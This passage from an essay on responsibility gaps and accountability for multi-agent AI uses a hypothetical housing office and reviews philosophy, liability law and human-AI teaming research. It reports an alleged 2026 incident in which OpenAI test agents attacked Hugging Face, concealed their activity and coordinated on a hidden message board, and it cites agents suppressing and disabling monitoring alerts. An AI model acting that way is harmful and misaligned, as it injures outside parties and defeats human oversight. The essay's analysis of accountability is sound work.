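Blame also fell unevenly after the fatal Uber crash of 2018. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault because she had been looking down, but Elish's idea can still apply, since it concerns whether the blame is out of proportion to the person's control.

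If a newspaper learned that the refused family had slept in a car, it would find one name, the official's, at the bottom of the list. The project manager's choice would be much harder to find and to describe in a headline. The official's signature prevents almost no errors, but it would benefit the city by drawing attention away from decisions made higher up. An organisation can avoid this by giving the person who signs real power over the result or by no longer asking for a signature.

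### Doubts about the gap

Several philosophers think the alarm about responsibility gaps is exaggerated. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the assumption that a commander has no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. In his view, superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. An officer can be responsible for what her soldiers do even if she cannot predict each of their movements.

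This argument fits the head of the housing department well, since she can change or stop the system. It works less well where nobody commands the whole exchange. The city's agent and the hostels' agents have different owners, none of whom can give orders to the others. In July 2026, OpenAI was in charge of the test but had never told its agents to work together. It could still be responsible for its precautions in isolating and watching them, though not for a command to cooperate.

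Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) treats moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can extend to new technologies. People can demand reasons, object and correct behaviour, and they can do at least some of this with machines. For example, the city could retrain or replace the third assessor. That would help future applicants, but the refused family might not see replacing software as holding someone responsible.

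Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the debate to an older dispute about reactive attitudes, which are feelings such as resentment and gratitude towards people for how they treat us. If being responsible means being a fitting target of resentment, replacing the assessor leaves the gap open, but there may be no gap if responsibility only requires being open to correction. Tigard's argument is therefore convincing only to someone who already accepts a broad idea of responsibility.

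Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks those who worry about gaps to explain when they occur and why they would be bad. The three conditions of Braham and van Hees partly answer the first question. On the second, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to prevent harm, that victims are less likely to receive compensation, and that moral feelings about a wrong become harder to make sense of. Königs has a good case on incentives and compensation, because fines and insurance can provide both without anyone being found to blame. They do less for a family that wants someone to admit a wrong, and people will disagree about how much that matters.

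Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that gaps exist but deny that they are always a moral problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report that Simpson and Müller compare AI to a bridge that collapses although everyone took reasonable precautions. On this view, a society may accept such accidents if it keeps the overall risk, and the risk to each person, as low as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes we know what reasonable precautions are for a system whose behaviour depends on many different actors, which is the question in dispute. The housing office has this difficulty because each contract set a tolerance of 2 percent, but nobody set one for the four agents together.

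Danaher, who warned about scapegoats, later argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers choices in which every option wrongs someone or sacrifices something important. Suppose one room is left for two families in equal need. A caseworker who must choose between them may carry the burden for years. If a machine chooses and nobody is responsible for the choice, she avoids that burden.

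This argument is humane for true ties, although a lottery would do the same and the families could check it more easily. But it is no reason to welcome a responsibility gap when a family loses its room because of a misread letter, which is an error rather than a tragic choice. Applicants can't tell ties from errors from the outside, so the city would have to show that a case was a tie before using this argument.

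### Could the agents be responsible?

Some philosophers would fill the gap by holding the machines responsible. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List compares AI systems with companies, which are also non-human agents that pursue goals. He and Pettit had earlier argued that a group is fit to be held responsible when it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options in light of the evidence, and has the control to act on its judgement. A company can meet these conditions through its board and procedures.

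Pettit also argued that a group can be responsible for something even when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in a draft of *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think such arguments conclude too quickly that no individual is responsible. That is a reason to examine each supplier and each member of the city's staff before blaming the group.

The four agents make morally significant choices every day, but they meet the other two conditions poorly. In the emergency aid case, a majority accepted both grounds for payment, yet a majority still refused to pay. A group that contradicts itself in this way has no settled judgement to answer for. The city also sets its voting rule, so the group can't change it. A consistency check and a procedure for revising decisions would bring the group closer to what List has in mind.

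List only tentatively defends the view that AI systems could be responsible. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or an arrangement transfers liability to someone else. The city could make such a liability arrangement now, without waiting for philosophers to agree on what a moral agent is.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately, as it finds useful, without settling what an AI system really is. A society could therefore make an AI system subject to sanctions without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

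Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model. Under it, a court can "arrest" a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused. This practice developed because shipowners were often abroad or hidden behind other companies. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives its owner. If it later causes harm, a court could seize its funds or its software. For this to work, the agent needs an "address", such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity, so that others can identify it and enforce its obligations.

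The proposal is persuasive for agents without owners, but the housing office's agents have owners. An assessor has no money to compensate a family, and if it were a legal person, its supplier could avoid paying by claiming that the assessor was liable. The proposal is also harder to apply to a group. The agents on the message board in July could post under any name, so a court would have had trouble identifying what to arrest.

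### The Accountability Horizon

In *The Accountability Horizon* (April 2026), Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to prove mathematically that once AI agents are autonomous enough, there may be no acceptable way to divide responsibility among individuals. Their model is a network of people and AI agents, with arrows showing who influences whom. Each AI agent acts partly as its human supervisor would and partly on a policy of its own.

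An agent's compound autonomy is the product of two measures, each between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the share of the agent's behaviour that follows its own policy, and epistemic autonomy is the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. An agent with 0.9 on both measures has a compound autonomy of 0.81.

A rule for dividing responsibility must then satisfy four axioms:

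- Attributability: only those who contributed causally to an outcome have a share of the responsibility for it.
- Foreseeability Bound: nobody's share is larger than the probability with which she could foresee that type of outcome, given what she knew and did.
- Non-Vacuity: at least one share exceeds some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to exactly 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that contain at least one person and one AI agent. For example, a caseworker instructs an assessor, the assessor sends ratings to the fourth agent, and the fourth agent reports to the caseworker, who then revises her instructions. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on the members of a loop, so by Attributability only those members can be responsible for them. They also argue that no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, where Λ is the lowest compound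 autonomy of any AI agent in the loop.

By the Foreseeability Bound, the shares of a loop with n members can therefore add up to at most n(1 − Λ). Completeness requires them to add up to 1. This is impossible if

Λ > 1 − 1/n.

The right-hand side is called the Accountability Horizon when n is the size of the smallest such loop. For a loop of three members, it is about 0.67. If both agents in the caseworker's loop have a compound autonomy of 0.81, each member's share of the responsibility is at most 0.19. The three shares then add up to at most 0.57, so at least 43 percent of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

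Tibebu and Shemtaga also work through an invented trading firm with a lowest compound autonomy of 0.621, just below the threshold. When they raise it to 0.700, 10 percent of the responsibility is left over. They also test the formula on 3,000 randomly generated networks and find no exceptions. Since they calculate the leftover share with the same formula, the test confirms that the program matches the algebra. They say the experiments check only internal consistency, not whether the model fits real systems.

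The proof never uses Non-Vacuity. It depends mainly on the Foreseeability Bound, which limits responsibility for a harm to the probability of that harm. This axiom is hard to accept. Suppose a landlord knows that his faulty boiler has a one in ten chance of killing his only tenant, and leaves it on. If the tenant dies, the axiom limits the landlord's share of responsibility to 10 percent. Nobody else contributed, so Completeness fails even without a loop or an AI. Most people would say that the landlord is fully responsible because he knew of the risk and ignored it.

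The boiler example also casts doubt on the claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold or without a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof of this claim assumes that everyone's foresight adds up to at least 1. They take that assumption from a principle of legal causation, but the principle concerns what caused a harm, not how probable the harm seemed beforehand.

Above the threshold, the proof also wrongly treats a limit on how much a person knows about the agents as a limit on how confidently she can predict the outcome. If an office refuses 95 percent of applicants, a caseworker can predict a refusal with 95 percent confidence while knowing nothing about how the agents reason. The cap of 0.19 would not apply to her, so the theorem doesn't hold as generally as Tibebu and Shemtaga state it.

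Even if the proof were sound, it would not cover most of what happens at the housing office. The agents' second reading is a loop with no person in it, and the official signs at the end of a chain. Tibebu and Shemtaga count systems without mixed loops as governable at any level of autonomy. Contrary to what research on oversight would suggest, their measure finds no difficulty with an official who signs without reading, while a caseworker who talks with the agents and corrects them could push the system over the threshold.

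They also claim that transparency and audits can't solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. But in their model, a tool that shows a supervisor what an agent believes lowers the agent's epistemic autonomy by definition. Transparency can therefore bring a system back below the threshold, though they describe this as reducing autonomy.

Strict responsibility, which requires neither fault nor foresight, falls outside the theorem because it drops the Foreseeability Bound. A rule could assign full responsibility for a wrongful refusal to one member of the loop, and the shares would add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga allow for this. They present their result as a choice in which a system can have any two of three things: high autonomy, shares limited by causation and foresight, and a complete division of responsibility.

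Vicarious responsibility, such as an employer's for her staff, can require giving up Attributability as well. In the model, someone outside the loop has no causal effect on outcomes within it. The city would therefore not be responsible if it had only bought and connected the agents, even though there would be no loop without the city. The model cannot be used to trace an outcome back to the people who set up the system, so it is a weak basis for judging the city's responsibility.

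Completeness is also questionable. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of a harm. The shares then add up to more than 1. Moral responsibility can work the same way. If two people push a car off a cliff together, each is more than half responsible for the wreck.

None of these rules would settle who deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "legal solutionism" for the belief that new liability rules alone will close the gaps. If a strict liability rule made the city pay for the family's night in a hotel, the family would not have to prove fault, but the project manager would still have to ask herself whether she should have tested the second reading.

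## Accountability as an institution

The project manager can ask herself whether she should have tested the second reading, but the refused family will learn the answer only if she has to give it to someone. Accountability is an arrangement that obliges her to answer. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional tribunal or a single journalist.

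Several things that resemble accountability fall outside this definition. If the city published every message between its agents, it would be transparent, but nobody in particular would be required to examine the messages or able to demand an answer. If it consulted applicants before choosing the suppliers, they would participate in the decision. Budgets and direct orders are forms of control. Monitoring an actor while it works is also different, because accountability basically takes place afterwards, according to *An Interactionist View of Accountability*.

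Bovens includes possible consequences because without them the actor only provides information. The consequences may be informal, such as bad publicity, and may come from someone other than the forum. For instance, many ombudsmen can't punish an agency, but a parliament can act on their findings.

### Answering without blame

Accountability depends on a person's position, whereas blame depends on what she knew and what she could have done. Suppose an inquiry finds that everyone involved in refusing the family took reasonable care. The head of the housing department may still have to appear before the city council and explain how the second reading lowered the rating and why her department used it. The council could conclude that nobody acted badly and still order the department to stop using it. This is not unfair to her, because the order corrects the procedure without punishing anyone.

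A person can also deserve blame without being accountable. The supplier's engineer who quietly changed her assessor's instructions may deserve blame, but she is not accountable to the city if nobody outside her company can question her.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the organisation itself to account, or the person at the top, or any member on behalf of all, or each person in proportion to her own contribution. He finds the last the fairest when punishment is at stake. A forum that holds the organisation to account needn't first work out which official met which conditions for responsibility. That suits AI-only collaboration, where such an inquiry might never end. The family could demand an answer from the city at once, and the question of individual blame could wait until someone proposed to discipline an employee.

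### A forum by invitation

METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI asked them to (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 29, nine days after OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, the parties agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

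OpenAI also set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, although nearly all the records Wijk and colleagues reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation, its planned remedies, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

The investigators took no payment but accepted free computing. They originally agreed to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, and at first worked with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice and supplied a broader set of 1,196 records. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, and they could not question the model that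 had led the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

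| Element of accountability | In this investigation |
|---|---|
| An actor and a forum | Present: OpenAI answered to outside researchers |
| An obligation | Weak: OpenAI took it on voluntarily and largely set the terms |
| Explanation and justification | Partial: OpenAI supplied records and staff, but did not have to justify its safeguards or its response |
| The actor's own conduct | Mostly missing: the questions concerned what the agents did |
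| Questions | Present, within the agreed scope |
| Judgement | Present for the agents' behaviour, but not for the company's precautions |
| Consequences | Informal: the investigators could publish but not penalise |

The most important gap is that the investigators had no mandate to judge the decisions people made at OpenAI. The company had switched off safeguards for the test, its on-call staff advised on June 27 that there was no need to stop the run, and the company resumed testing on July 7. OpenAI's report covers some of these decisions, but it is the company's account of its own conduct.

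The weak obligation also affected how the investigators worked. They write that they knew they might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and their candour makes the report more credible. But a court or an inspector with the power to demand records would not have to worry about discouraging future invitations.

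Bovens allows that an obligation can be self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit, so the investigation was genuine. It produced detailed public findings a little over six weeks after the attack, much sooner than any public authority did.

### What public authorities have done since

The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24, two days before Wijk and colleagues published. In September, Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after the company had detected the behaviour. His criticism concerns the conduct that the July agreement had left out.

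In October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, it demanded documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials. The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has said that he avoids treating AI systems as people. In The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, he argues that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. That is a sound reason to question companies rather than agents, but it fits the July attack less well, since nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

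*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware's justice department has also served a subpoena, a year after it approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company. The European Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. However, Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official believes the Act can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. Until someone settles this, the companies can dispute whether the AI Office is their forum.

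California went furthest, suing OpenAI on November 16 for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the event "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and argues that it was entirely foreseeable because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state thus holds the organisation to account without first identifying an engineer at fault.

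IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The complaint also mentions more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents to the state itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

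OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A spokesperson also cited the publication of independent reports as evidence of the company's efforts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company can therefore publicly defend its precautions by citing an investigation that did not examine them.

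These authorities can add the obligation and the consequences that the invited investigation lacked. So far they have mostly asked questions, and no court has ruled on California's claims. Each authority also asks the questions its own law permits. The FTC, for example, might ask whether OpenAI misled its customers rather than why the on-call staff let the run continue.

### A party for every agent, and one for the exchange

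An organisation can prepare for such questions before anything goes wrong. It can name an answerable party for every agent, as Reid and colleagues recommend, which establishes who the actor is. At the housing office, three suppliers and the city would each be answerable for an agent. But if the family asks why the assessors' ratings moved closer together, each supplier can truthfully reply that its own agent followed the procedure, so someone must also be answerable for the exchange between the agents.

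Who can be held accountable depends on how far one organisation's authority reaches. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of deployment. Under "singular governance", one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system. Under "federated governance", several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules. In "open environments", agents meet through public infrastructure with no central authority.

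The city's four agents belong in the singular tier if the contracts let the city inspect and change all of them. The head of the housing department can then answer for the exchange. When the fourth agent books rooms from hostel companies' agents, the arrangement is federated at best. The city and the hostels would need to appoint someone, perhaps the booking platform's operator, to answer for their shared rules. If the fourth agent searched the internet for rooms and dealt with unknown sellers' agents, the city could answer only for its decision to allow this. Reid and colleagues identify some risks that no existing actor is responsible for, but they don't recommend policies to address them.

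In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The regulator asks organisations to restrict in advance which tools and data an agent can use, to divide responsibilities among the companies and users involved, and to decide which actions need a person's approval. It also asks them to give each agent an identity that can be traced to a responsible person or department. An organisation that followed this advice would be much better able to answer questions, but the framework doesn't create a forum with the power to ask them.

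An agent's identity links conduct to an actor. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo that grew out of a 2026 workshop in Paris, recommends standardised agent IDs and registries. These would work rather like number plates, which let police trace a car's owner, who must then say who was driving. A registry would not help with outcomes that no single agent produced, such as the combined effect of several hostels' booking conditions.

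### Records that nobody can quietly change

A forum also needs evidence that the parties can't dispute or rewrite. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a paper by two engineers at Duke University, proposes a system for producing it. Each agent signs every message with a secret key, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states what the message is meant to change. At regular intervals, the software computes a short code from all the messages in that period and publishes it. If anyone altered a message afterwards, the messages would produce a code that didn't match the original, which all parties hold.

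After a harmful outcome, the software discards messages whose effects never reached it. It then looks for a smallest set of messages, X, whose removal would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while holding another set, W, as it was. Everyone with a message in X receives a degree of responsibility of

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|),

where |X| and |W| are the numbers of messages in the two sets. If an agent's messages belong to several such sets, its highest degree counts. Suppose the third assessor and a hostel's agent each sent a message that was enough to cost a family its room. Both messages would have to go to save the room, so each agent receives ½. If only one message had been enough to cost the family the room, its sender would receive 1. The degrees needn't add up to 1, so the method avoids the demand for complete shares that caused trouble in Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem. It can also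 grade an omission, such as a supervisor's failure to send a required stop command.

Du and Chen distinguish causal involvement from culpability, which requires that someone breached a duty registered in advance. This distinction protects innocent agents from blame. In Du and Chen's example, a malicious insider programs her agent to cause harm whenever a message arrives from an innocent agent, and to cite that message. The innocent agent is then a cause of the harm, but it is not culpable because it breached no duty.

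The same protection would apply at the housing office, where the third assessor misread a letter but stayed within the 2 percent its contract allowed. The software would report that the message contributed to the refusal but that nobody was culpable. That might be correct, but the council would still have to ask who registered duties for each agent but none for the four together.

Du and Chen tested Audita in two settings. When groups of language-model agents solved school mathematics problems, Audita made about a third as many errors in attributing responsibility as a language model judging the record. The second test used CulpaBench, a set of simulated incidents that Du and Chen based on public records of robot accidents. Audita assigned responsibility exactly as they had planted it and blamed nobody for genuine accidents, while the judging models always named someone. Forged records did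 not change its verdicts. Because Du and Chen built both the system and the benchmark, the perfect score is better evidence that Audita works as designed than that it would perform well in a housing office, where people disagree about what counts as an error.

The guarantees assume that operators can rerun the system exactly, that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a key. When rented models vary from run to run, operators have to replace the exact rerun with a statistical estimate. The July attack would have violated the second assumption, because even a perfect record of approved messages would have omitted the message board.

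### Delegation, checking and stopping

Limits on delegation keep actions traceable to the party that has to answer for them. In July, agents passed assignments on to other agents, which divided them up again. The city could allow its fourth agent to delegate only powers that it holds itself, forbid recipients to pass them on, and record each transfer. These limits would make the system less flexible, since an assessor that received a letter in an unfamiliar language could no longer recruit a translating agent without permission.

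Separation of duties makes the forum's evidence more independent. In bookkeeping, the employee who approves a payment shouldn't also keep the accounts. For the same reason, the fourth agent at the housing office shouldn't be able to edit the only log of its own decisions. An agent that can switch off its own monitor can also prevent a forum from getting answers to its questions. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites an October 2026 disclosure in which OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

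A forum that can stop a system can impose consequences, since Bovens counts a veto as one. It matters who holds this power. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run in June, but no outsider who could have stopped it knew about it. The city council could let its auditor suspend the agents until the department has answered her questions, as long as people are ready to allocate the rooms in the meantime.

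For faster-moving dangers, the Cooperative AI Foundation recommends automated containment that responds at the speed of AI systems. Such containment is control rather than accountability, and when agents send thousands of messages an hour, it may be the only control that is fast enough. It contributes to accountability if someone later has to explain why the mechanism stopped the agents or failed to stop them.

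### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, or liability without fault, a party has to pay for certain harm even if it was not careless. Defenders of this rule argue that whoever profits from a risk and can reduce it should bear the cost, and that victims shouldn't have to prove carelessness inside a company they can't inspect.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive follows this approach. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but she doesn't have to prove fault. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

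The directive also eases the burden of proof. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

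This last rule determines who pays once at least one company is liable, but not whether any company is. Each assessor at the housing office met its specification, and the harm came from the second reading. Courts must consider how a product can be expected to interact with others, so a supplier that knew its assessor would adjust to other agents' ratings might have sold a defective product. That argument is weaker for a hostel's booking agent, whose maker may never have heard of the other hostels' conditions. The city connected the agents, but a public office performing a public task probably wouldn't count as the manufacturer of the combination.

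Companies also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. A supplier could argue that nobody can yet predict how its agent will behave among other agents. If courts accept this argument too readily, the defence will protect the suppliers whose products are hardest to predict.

The directive also covers only a narrow range of damage: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. It does not cover missing out on a room, or discrimination alone. If a child fell ill after a night in the car, the family might have a claim, but it would have to link the illness to a defect. Hugging Face could not use the directive, because only natural persons can claim. Other harm falls under national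 law, because the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

### Scapegoats and settlements

One objection to naming an answerable person is that she becomes a scapegoat. If the city printed the housing official's name on every letter and called this accountability, she would become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for errors she had little power to prevent. The objection is decisive against that arrangement, but weaker if the city names the head of the department, who can change the contracts, pay for more caseworkers and suspend the agents. It is weaker still if the department head must explain every serious error but faces personal sanctions only for what she herself did or neglected.

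Holding only the organisation to account carries the opposite risk, because everyone in it can avoid answering for their own decisions. A fine that the city pays from its budget may not trouble the person who signed a contract forbidding joint tests. The council therefore needs an answer from the organisation and the power to question individuals.

Critics of strict liability object that it compensates people without requiring anyone to find out what went wrong. A supplier that expects to pay for 20 wrongful refusals a year can add the cost to its price and never ask why they happen. It can also settle each claim on condition that the family keeps quiet. Defenders can point to the directive's disclosure rules, but these help only in cases that reach court. They can also point to insurers, who have reason to investigate before they set a premium. But an insurer needs to know how often losses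 occur, and it can learn that without finding out why a particular family lost its room.

Aviation separates the two tasks. Under international rules, air accident investigators look for causes to prevent further accidents, and leave blame and compensation to the courts. Unlike Wijk and colleagues, they don't need an airline's invitation. A city could copy this on a small scale by letting its auditor see every log and requiring her to publish her findings, even after a claim has been settled. The department might pay for the family's hotel the next morning and still have to explain to the council a month later why nobody had tested the second reading.

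## What human participation is for

Suppose the city fixes every fault in its housing office. The four agents now judge need as accurately as anyone could, whatever language an applicant writes in. Each refused applicant gets a true explanation she can understand, and an insurer promptly compensates anyone the office wrongs. The council then removes the last people from the process, so no caseworker reads a file and no official signs the list. Does the city lose anything, apart from some jobs?

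In the thought experiment, removing people doesn't matter if they were there only to catch errors, answer questions and take responsibility. Anyone who still objects has to name another purpose for human participation. The four main candidates are improving the results, keeping institutions responsive, making decisions legitimate, and giving the people who take part achievement and skill. The thought experiment excludes the first by assuming that the agents are already as accurate as possible. No real office can assume that, so the evidence on human contributions still matters.

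### Participation, control and consent

A person participates in an activity if she takes part in it and her reasons can shape its aims or result. Participation differs from control, since a voter participates in an election without controlling it, and the head of the housing department could control the agents completely while no applicant had any say. It also differs from consent, which means accepting something that others have shaped. A patient who signs a form before an operation consents to it but doesn't help plan it.

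The mother of two barely participates when she applies for a room. Her sister's letter affects her rating, but the agents treat it as evidence under criteria she can't question. The form has no place for her to argue that a child's two-hour journey to school should count towards urgency.

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, proposed a way to tell real participation from token participation. Her examples came from federal programmes that invited poor residents to discuss plans for their neighbourhoods but often gave them no power to change the plans. The ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how much power citizens have over the result.

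| Rung | Arnstein's group | What it could mean at the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Applicants sit on a powerless committee so that the city can advertise their support |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Refused applicants attend a course on managing their lives |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | The city publishes its criteria but takes no replies |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | A survey asks for opinions that nobody has to act on |
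| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Two hand-picked applicants join a board of twelve |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Applicants and the department negotiate the criteria and must agree on changes |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Former applicants hold a majority on the board that sets the criteria |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | A residents' organisation runs the office |

Better software doesn't move the city up this ladder. An agent could interview all 400 applicants, understand their complaints and answer each one courteously, but this would still be consultation if nobody had to act on what the applicants said. By the same test, caseworkers who can change the assessors' instructions have some power over the result, while the official with 72 seconds per case has almost none.

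Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder simplifies, since neither citizens nor officials are a united group. A higher rung is probably not always better either, since a residents' organisation with full control might favour people its members know. The ladder can help the city find out whether an invitation to participate is genuine, but it doesn't settle how much power applicants should have.

### Do people improve the results?

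The first argument is practical. People know or notice things that the agents miss, and a process that uses both does better than either alone. Applicants should get the best decision available, so the city should keep people in the process.

Many experiments have tested the middle premise. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). In over 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

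The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs with 81 percent accuracy, an AI system with 73 percent, and the two together with 90 percent. When the same researchers used the same design for spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. Someone who is worse than the machine tends to overrule it in the wrong cases.

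Most of those systems predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI beat about 70 percent of people without it. The combinations again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

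The second figure is less certain than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI system working alone. The results also varied greatly between experiments. AI agents carried out nearly the whole review, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. The review includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models in it are probably well behind those in use by late 2026.

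On average, adding a person to a capable system has not improved its results. This counts against having an official receive a finished list with the power to overrule it. Giving people and machines different parts of the work looks more promising. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did better than those that didn't, whether measured against people alone or against whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these comparisons are exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too.

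A caseworker who telephones the mother's sister would do a separate part of the work by adding a fact that no agent had, whereas the official only judges the same file again. But this kind of advantage can disappear. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants were less likely to be right when they talked with the model for more than one turn. Participants may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. If so, the gain came from what people knew and the model didn't, and it shrinks as models learn more. The caseworker's advantage could disappear too, because an agent that can make telephone calls could ring the sister.

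Some recent studies of human-AI teams include no people. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) gave 38 archaeology problems to an AI agent, working alone or with one or two "human" specialists simulated by the same language model. The agent scored 0.71 out of 1 alone and 0.63 with two simulated specialists and no agreed structure. The score rose to 0.76 when the team first recorded who knew what and chose who had to approve which steps.

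The gap between 0.71 and 0.76 is within the margin of error, so the clearer finding is that structure helped the three-member team. This is a reason to assign responsibilities before work starts, but the experiment provides little evidence about human colleagues because it tested only AI systems working together.

These experiments need a correct answer to score against, such as the species of a bird, so they can't measure what people contribute by deciding what the correct answer should depend on. People have to make that decision in emergency housing. When the mother argues that a long journey to school should count, she is giving the council a reason to change its criteria rather than correcting an error in how it applied them. Even the perfectly accurate agents in the thought experiment are accurate only by criteria that someone chose, and those criteria could become outdated if nobody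 who deals with families has a say in them.

### Institutions that need people

The second argument concerns power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system trying to seize it. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

- The economy, the state and culture broadly serve people. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without human labour and thought.
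- AI can increasingly replace that labour and thought.
- As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and deliberate steering becomes harder too.
- A loss of influence in one area speeds up the loss in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence the law.

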